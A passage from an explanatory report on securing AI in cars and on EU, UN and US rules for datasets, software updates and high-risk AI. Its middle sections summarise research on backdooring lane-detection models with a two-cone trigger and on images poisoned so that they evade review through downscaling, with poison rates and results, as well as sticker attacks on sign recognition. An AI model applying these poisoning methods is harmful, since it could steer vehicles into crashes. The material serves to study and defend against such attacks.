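Developers can also overestimate a model's performance in testing. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if one goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the model is tested on an image it was practically trained on. The same problem arises when both sets come from the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public road-mapping datasets in which measured performance fell significantly once the researchers kept the training and test locations apart.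 A perceptual hash can find near-identical pictures, but not different-looking pictures of the same junction.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to issue than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to specify, design, build, check and maintain a dataset as they would any other safety-critical part.

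Suppose the maker wants its car to detect pedestrians at night. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Stage | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement for the model | Detect at least 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres at night |
| Dataset requirement | Include at least 300 different pedestrians in the night test, on lit and unlit roads |
| Design | Choose cities, seasons, cameras and labelling rules |
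| Implementation | Record, select and label the pictures |
| Verification | Count the pedestrians and check the labels |
| Validation | Test whether the data are good enough for real night driving |
| Maintenance | Add new scenes, such as riders on electric scooters |

The figure of 300 comes from the same calculation as the passport gate's test. If the model missed 1% of pedestrians, the probability that it would find all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

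*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that the specification calls for a two-way link between each safety requirement and its data. Developers can then see whether any requirement lacks data and, if they later have to delete a supplier's pictures, which requirements they need to retest.

Abbaspour and colleagues give sample requirements with pass and fail rules. One sets a minimum of 2,200 frames of real-world test data. If a camera takes ten frames a second and each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, 2,200 frames may show only 44 people. A model that found all 44 could still miss up to 6.6% of pedestrians, at the same level of confidence.

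The second example requires 10,000 labelled images. A set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled rightly fails, but 10,000 labelled images all taken on sunny afternoons would pass. A third example excludes pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. This makes labelling more reliable, but it also removes a child whose head is just visible behind a parked car. *Verification* shows that a dataset meets its requirements, and *validation* has to show that those requirements were the right ones.

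Developers can look for such gaps early by going through each requirement with prompts such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For example, "no pedestrians at night" or "wrong outlines in rain" may suggest a requirement that nobody had written down. The method depends on the participants' experience.

The specification lists nine properties of a safe dataset, including completeness, traceability, and independence between training and test data. One of the nine is integrity, and most of the others relate to validity.

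*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the model. According to the framework, this hasn't happened for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand control back to a person. A developer can therefore follow every step of the specification for a 99% target without knowing whether 99% is safe enough.

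### Two traffic cones and a poisoned lane model

Carmakers often hire outside companies to label pictures, and a dishonest labeling company could poison the data. Han, Yang and colleagues tested this on four kinds of lane-detection model in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022). The trigger for their backdoor was two traffic cones close together near the edge of the next lane, one standing and one lying on its side.

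The researchers took a public set of 3,626 training pictures, added the cones to between 20 and 100 of them, and redrew the lane in those pictures so that it led the wrong way. They trained each model on the altered set and tested it on 50 pictures with the cones and the same 50 without. The table gives the average angle between the correct direction of travel and the model's when the cones are in view.

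| Lane model | No poisoned pictures | 20 poisoned | 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

A car that held a 24° error for 10 metres would end up about 4 metres to one side, more than the width of a typical lane. Twenty pictures are only 0.55% of the training set, and using five times as many made little difference. Without the cones, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones, so they would have passed an ordinary test.

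Because a careful checker might notice the redrawn lanes, the researchers made a second kind of poison that exploits the way developers shrink pictures before training. The shrinking program gives some pixels much more weight than others. By changing mainly those pixels, an attacker can make a picture that looks normal at full size but shows a different road, with the cones, once shrunk. The label is correct for the full-size picture that people check but wrong for the shrunken one used to train the model. With 100 such pictures, the average errors were between 21° and 35°. People would have to check the pictures after shrinking to catch this attack.

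Han and colleagues also tried the attack on two real vehicles, a development vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle detected a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into the trees at the roadside. The researchers ran these demonstrations in a car park and on a road without measuring a success rate, and neither vehicle was a production car.

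A later team that included engineers from the Chinese carmaker Changan used triggers that blend in better, such as a patch of mud. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned 10% of the training data. The attack had a 57% success rate on 100 photographs the team took on closed roads with real cones, but no vehicle steered by the model's output. In a separate test, retraining a poisoned model on clean data lowered the success rate only from 74% to 64%. *BadDreamer* (2026) extends this kind of poisoning to models that predict what the road will look like next.

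### Attacks on cars already on sale

An attack that works on a research model may fail on a complete car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of stickers that hide a traffic sign from a camera, which don't involve the training data. The tests used four car models from popular brands in the United States, in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The attacks worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported 51.6% on average.

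One likely reason is that many cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign in every picture the car takes. If it hides the sign in 90% of pictures and the car takes 20 independent ones, the chance that it hides the sign in all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Storing signs also helps an attacker who puts up a fake one, because a single detection is enough. If the car detects the fake as a real sign in only 5% of pictures, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 independent pictures is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

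This is reassuring about one kind of attack on some cars. It is less reassuring about poisoned lane models, because a backdoor that gives the same wrong answer in picture after picture wouldn't depend on luck in the same way.

### Secure start-up and signed updates

Once the model has passed its tests, the maker converts it for the car's chip and tests it again, because conversion can change its behaviour. The maker then has to make sure the car runs only this version.

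A modern car contains dozens of small computers. In a *secure start-up*, a permanent program in the computer's chip uses the maker's public key to check the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the perception model. A secure start-up does not run a program that fails its check, whereas the measured start-up of a rented server records what ran so that somebody elsewhere can judge it. The permanent program and the maker's key are the roots of trust for a secure start-up.

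If a car refuses to run software because one file is damaged, its brakes could stop working. To avoid this, the maker can keep a spare copy of essential software and let the car start with only its self-driving functions switched off. An ordinary processor might need about 8 seconds to check a 2-gigabyte model by hashing it, so a car may need special hardware to do this faster.

An update over the mobile network typically goes through these steps:

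1. The maker signs a manifest that covers the new files, the type of car and the version number.
2. The car downloads the files and checks the signature, the hashes and the type of car.
3. It waits until it is parked and has enough battery charge.
4. It writes the new software to a spare part of its memory and keeps the old version.
5. It restarts with the new version, and goes back to the old one if that fails.

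Old versions are also a danger because their signatures stay valid. An attacker could send the car last year's software, with a flaw the maker has since fixed. To prevent this, the chip can keep a counter that only goes up and reject any version numbered below it. The car should raise the counter only after the new version has run successfully. Otherwise, it can't return to the previous version if the update fails.

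### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

In the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for each type of car before selling it. Two UN regulations set conditions for that approval. (The EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle rules like these.)

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cybersecurity. An authority first examines how the maker manages security and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each type of car, the maker must then assess the risks, protect the car against them, test the protection and manage risks from suppliers. The authority tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks, but checks the handling of suppliers through documents. After the sale, the maker must watch for attacks and report at least once a year.

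An annex lists threats that every maker must consider. They include stolen signing keys, a forced return to old software, and parts "engineered to enable an attack". Another is software that an attacker alters before an update, while the update process works properly. If the attacker alters the software before the maker signs the update, the signature will be valid and the car will accept it. The list doesn't mention poisoned training data, so a maker would have to include it under its general duty to consider other relevant risks.

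Regulation 156 covers software updates and has been in force since January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). According to a summary by the Italian engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the car must verify that an update is authentic and unaltered, start installing it only with enough power, and be able to restore the old version. The maker must keep a record of every hardware and software version in the approved car. Inspectors can read an identification number from the vehicle that shows which approved software it should contain.

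If a retrained perception model changes how the emergency brake behaves, the carmaker has to work out whether the existing approval still covers the car. The software identification number helps an inspector find a car with the wrong version, but it doesn't show that the new model detects pedestrians any better.

Governments still disagree over whether one authority should both certify a carmaker's management and approve its cars. In March 2026, Germany reported a case in which two authorities had split these tasks, which made it harder to assess problems and enforce the rules. It proposed that a single authority do both. Britain replied that the change would have "huge consequences" for carmakers that use several authorities, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

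### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for cars that drive without a human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July of draft Regulation 185, which governs approvals. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Under a different agreement, the forum also adopted a parallel text that countries can put into national law.

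A driverless system has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the evidence that a maker must provide:

- a safety management system that outsiders can audit
- proof that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
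- a *safety case*, which sets out claims about safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence
- reports of serious events after the sale
- a recorder in each car that stores data about how the system drove

These demands apply to the whole driving system, and none is specific to AI or training data. A maker that uses a learned perception model would have to cover it in the safety case. The maker might claim that the car detects pedestrians at night, argue from the rate of missed pedestrians, and offer its dataset requirements and test results as evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 is an obvious source for this part of the safety case, but an auditor would still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

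Road tests alone could hardly show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one fatal accident every 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. If the maker then retrains the perception model, it is unclear how many of those miles still count. Simulation lets a maker repeat millions of difficult situations after each update, which is why the regulation calls for checking whether the simulation itself is credible.

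### The US connected-vehicle rule

The United States isn't part of the UN approval system. In January 2025, its Commerce Department issued a rule for judging some car technology by who made it. The reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles*, is that China or Russia may compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States.

The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and has three parts:

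| What the rule bars | From |
|---|---|
| Chinese- or Russian-linked software for outside communication or automated driving | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of connected cars by makers with sufficient links to China or Russia, even if they build them in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Chinese- or Russian-linked communication hardware | Model year 2030 |

The bureau defines automated driving software as software that lets a car operate without a driver's input. A perception model that only helps an attentive driver stay in lane therefore seems to fall outside the ban, even though its mistakes could cause the same crash. Cars already on the road are also exempt.

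Companies must investigate their suppliers and file a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). They can ask for permission to make an otherwise prohibited sale. The department has also issued three general authorisations that narrow the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*).

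The software ban and the ban on linked makers now apply to 2027 models. In June 2026, the department refused permission to Polestar, a Swedish brand that China's Geely group controls, even though it builds one of its models in South Carolina. *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (Popa, 2026) reported the refusal. Ford has asked to keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China and had sold in the United States for years. *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described this as a request on 1 December.

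A bill in Congress would extend the restrictions by adding ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*).

### The case for judging software by its origin

A test covers only the version of the software tested, and whoever controls the updates can later replace it. If a government orders a supplier to send a harmful update, the supplier can sign it with its genuine key, and the update will pass every check in the car. The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors showed that testing also can't rule out a backdoor that its developer has hidden well. Someone who can't verify a component may reasonably ask who could force its maker to misuse it.

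Governments do use such powers, as the American order against Anthropic's models showed. China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous monitoring and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). These functions can help a carmaker fix dangerous faults, but they also provide the kind of remote access that worries the Commerce Department.

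### Objections to the rule

A supplier's nationality shows who might put pressure on it, but not whether anyone has altered its software. Criminals got malicious code into LiteLLM and Trivy, though neither project had Chinese or Russian owners. A dishonest labelling company could poison an American carmaker's data as easily as a Chinese carmaker's.

According to Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations*, the rule exempts software that developers wrote before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese- or Russian-linked company has changed it since. This makes sense if the main worry is future updates, because such a company can no longer make any. But the exemption would also allow a backdoor written in February 2026 to stay in the car.

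Another objection is that the rule protects American carmakers from competition. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security prohibition on sales*, an entry in a database of government measures, classifies the rule as an import ban under international trade. This classification describes what the rule does but doesn't prove why the department wrote it. Still, American carmakers benefit from a ban that applies regardless of security evidence, as they do from the 100% tariff that the United States put on Chinese electric cars in 2024.

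Other details fit the security explanation better. The rule covers Russia, which is not a serious competitor in the American car market, and it causes trouble for Ford. A trade measure also wouldn't need to distinguish communication software from the rest of the car. The rule can plausibly serve both purposes. The department could best answer the suspicion by publishing what evidence a linked company would need to get an authorisation.

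### A sound component and a faulty one

Suppose a carmaker can choose between two perception modules for a self-driving car. A Chinese-owned supplier offers one that works well and has no backdoor. An American supplier offers one that often misses pedestrians at night because its developers trained it mostly on daytime images.

| Check | Sound module, barred supplier | Faulty module, approved supplier |
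|---|---|---|
| Signature at start-up | Passes | Passes |
| Dataset review under ISO/PAS 8800 | Passes | Fails if the requirements cover night driving |
| Safety case for automated driving | Can pass | Should fail |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Fails without an authorisation | Passes |

The American rule rejects the better module and leaves other safety rules to catch the worse one. The UN approach distinguishes the two modules much better. It would have more trouble if the American module had a backdoor that activated only beside two traffic cones, because both modules might then pass every test. The American rule would still reject the better one.

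The comparison changes if the Chinese-owned supplier can update its module directly. The carmaker's evidence then covers only the version it tested, which the supplier could replace the next day. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to manage that risk, whatever the supplier's nationality. The carmaker could obtain the source code, build the module itself, sign every update with its own key and block the module's connection to the supplier. The supplier could then no longer change the car's software remotely, though a backdoor already in the module would remain.

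## What the EU AI Act requires in these industries

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to AI in almost every industry, but its detailed data and security requirements apply only to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Several systems that criminals have reason to fool fall outside that class, including payment-fraud detectors and probably passport gates.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that is covered by a product law in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and fewer fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model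 is both provider and deployer.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the Omnibus moved the dates but left the duties on data, logs and security almost unchanged.

### The duties and the four resources

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, tune and test their systems. Providers must know where the data came from and how people prepared and labelled them, and must look for biases and gaps. The data have to suit the system's purpose, represent the people concerned well enough and, as far as possible, be "free of errors and complete". These requirements mostly concern validity, with some attention to provenance. Article 10 doesn't mention hashes or signatures. If somebody planted 250 false records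 among a million loan records, the data would still be 99.975% correct, and the provider might honestly believe they were as free of errors as possible.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names attacks that providers should consider. These include data poisoning and *model poisoning*, which the Act describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises this as a call for measures against such attacks, but the Act requires them only "where appropriate". It also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A developer who hides a backdoor in its own model isn't a third party, so a buyer would have to rely on other parts of the Act, such as the accuracy requirement.

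Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A bank that kept only six months of logs might delete the record of a loan decision before learning that the decision was wrong. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to sign the logs or protect them from later changes.

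| Resource | Main duties | What has no specific duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Article 10 on quality and origin; Article 15 on data poisoning | Hashes or signatures for datasets |
| Algorithms and code | Documents on the system's logic, software versions and outside tools | A bill of materials, or a check that the program matches its code |
| Model | Article 15 on accuracy and model poisoning | A signature on the weights; a search for the developer's own backdoors |
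| Infrastructure | A description of the hardware; security measures in general | Attestation of the machine |

The Act has no article devoted to infrastructure. It addresses the subject most directly in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under this recital, providers should consider the underlying IT infrastructure "as appropriate" when they choose security measures. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. A bank could therefore run its loan model on a rented server whose administrator can read the memory, and still argue that it complies.

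Providers must also have written agreements with their suppliers on what information and help the suppliers will give them. The Act exempts suppliers who offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. LiteLLM and Trivy, the two free tools that attackers corrupted in March 2026, would probably qualify. The exemption is reasonable, since volunteers can't sign a contract with everyone who downloads their work, but it leaves providers to check such tools on their own.

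For credit scoring and most border uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it meets the Act's requirements. Like an attestation, this declaration is only as reliable as the organisation that makes it. Authorities can later demand the documents and logs.

### Which systems are covered

| System | Do the high-risk duties apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank model that scores people for loans | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring |
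| Bank model that detects payment fraud | No | Annex III makes an exception for fraud detection |
| Face match when someone opens an account by phone | No | Annex III leaves out one-to-one verification |
| Border search for one person among many files | Yes | Annex III lists identification at borders |
| Border tool that rates a traveller's security or migration risk | Yes | Annex III lists such assessments |
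| Program that checks whether a passport is genuine | No | Annex III makes an exception for verifying travel documents |
| Gate that compares a traveller with the passport photo | Probably not | This is one-to-one verification |
| Morph detector in a passport office | Probably not | No entry in Annex III seems to fit |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | Not directly | Vehicle law applies instead |

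The credit entry covers only systems that score people, not models that rate companies. Providers can usually exempt a system from Annex III by showing that it does only a minor task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does. A bank might instead argue that a simple scorecard isn't AI, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

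A payment-fraud detector doesn't measure creditworthiness, so it would probably be outside the Act's high-risk entry for credit scoring even without the exception for fraud detection. The exception matters more for a program that looks for fraud in loan applications. If a bank bought a fraud detector and began using its score to decide who gets a loan, the bank would change the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties.

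The passport gate is harder to classify. Annex III's entry on biometrics excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The entry on borders covers "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, and its only exception is for verifying travel documents. A lawyer could argue that this entry covers the gate because the gate recognises the traveller. The airport could reply that the Act defines identification as a database search, and that comparing a face with a passport photo is part of verifying the passport.

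The Act clearly covers a border search among many files, but its strictest safeguards for biometrics probably do not apply. Those safeguards require logs that show which inputs led to a match, and two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. They apply to *remote* identification, which the Act defines as taking place without the person's active involvement, and a traveller who stops and looks into a camera is actively involved.

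Cars come under a different part of the Act because the EU's vehicle approval laws are in Section B of Annex I. Articles 10, 12 and 15 don't apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must take those articles "into account" when it writes certain detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026, but the Act sets no deadline for such rules for cars. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the laws in Section B are expected to include matching requirements "in due course". The Omnibus also moved factory machinery to Section B, and for machinery it gives the Commission a deadline of 2 August 2028.

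Until then, a carmaker works mainly from the UN vehicle regulations. Annex III does list safety components for managing road traffic, so an AI system that controls traffic lights may have to meet Article 10, but a car's perception model does not.

Systems outside the high-risk class still have to comply with other laws. For example, DORA applies to a bank's fraud detector, and data protection law applies to any system that processes people's faces.

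### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
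| AI in large EU databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |
| Other older high-risk systems | After a significant change in design | Unchanged |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. For Section B products, including cars, the August 2028 date doesn't by itself bring in the duties on data, logging and security.

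The large databases include the Entry/Exit System, which began recording travellers in October 2025. Its face and fingerprint matching may therefore run for more than five years before it has to comply with the Act. Even then, the Act is unlikely to help travellers whom the system wrongly lists as overstayers because it didn't record their exit, since the part that counts the days of their stay isn't AI.

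### The standards that are to define compliance

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy for loan models. The provider must choose its metrics and passing thresholds before testing, and declare the resulting accuracy in the instructions. An authority that thinks a threshold is too low has little in the text to compare it with.

*Harmonised standards* are meant to supply the detail. CEN and its sister body CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and submits those that accurately reflect the law for listing in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods are good enough.

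The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have them ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A month later, the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" texts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

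CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286, on 30 July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to control its own work. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Banks will get less from it than other providers, because the Act already treats most of their quality management duties as fulfilled if they follow financial law. No standard for data, logging or cybersecurity seems to have reached that stage by early December.

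The people writing the cybersecurity standard also have to clarify the Act's terms. In machine learning research, robustness concerns unwanted changes in a model's output, whether accidental or caused by an attack. Article 15 covers accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, so mud on a road sign and a malicious sticker fall under different paragraphs even if the model makes the same mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to bring the legal terms closer to those used in research.

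A product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, covers them.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure the drafting of EU standards for AI becomes more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

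### Whether the delay was justified

Under the original timetable, the duties for credit scoring and border systems would have started three days after the first standard was announced and ten weeks before it became applicable. The Omnibus gives the lateness of standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the late appointment of national authorities. Without standards, a provider might pay for tests that a later standard rejects, and two countries might judge the same loan model differently. Banks in the EU welcomed the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

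The drawback of the delay is that it lets more AI systems qualify for the exemption for older systems. Suppose two companies sell similar loan models to private banks, one for the first time on 1 December 2027 and the other two days later. The second company has to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the first can go on selling new copies of its model without meeting any of them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption.

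This also gives a bank a reason to keep an old model when it ought to replace it. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining a model on newer loans counts as a significant change in its design. If it does, most credit models will come under the duties within a few years, because banks have to update them as their customers change. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the duties for decades by keeping the same design.

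The lack of standards justifies postponing vague requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. It's a weaker reason to postpone the logging duty, which providers could largely meet without a standard. It doesn't justify exempting older private systems indefinitely, because the EU could have given providers the extra time and still set a final deadline for those systems, as it did for those of public authorities.

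Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, objects to the delay for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the Omnibus postponed them without fixing them, so providers will face the same requirements in December 2027.

Providers may also face these duties before all the standards are ready. The first standard became applicable about 11 weeks after it was announced. If the others are announced by the end of 2026 and take as long, they will be usable by mid-March 2027, leaving providers about eight and a half months to apply them. Any further delay would shorten that time, because the duties will begin on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready.
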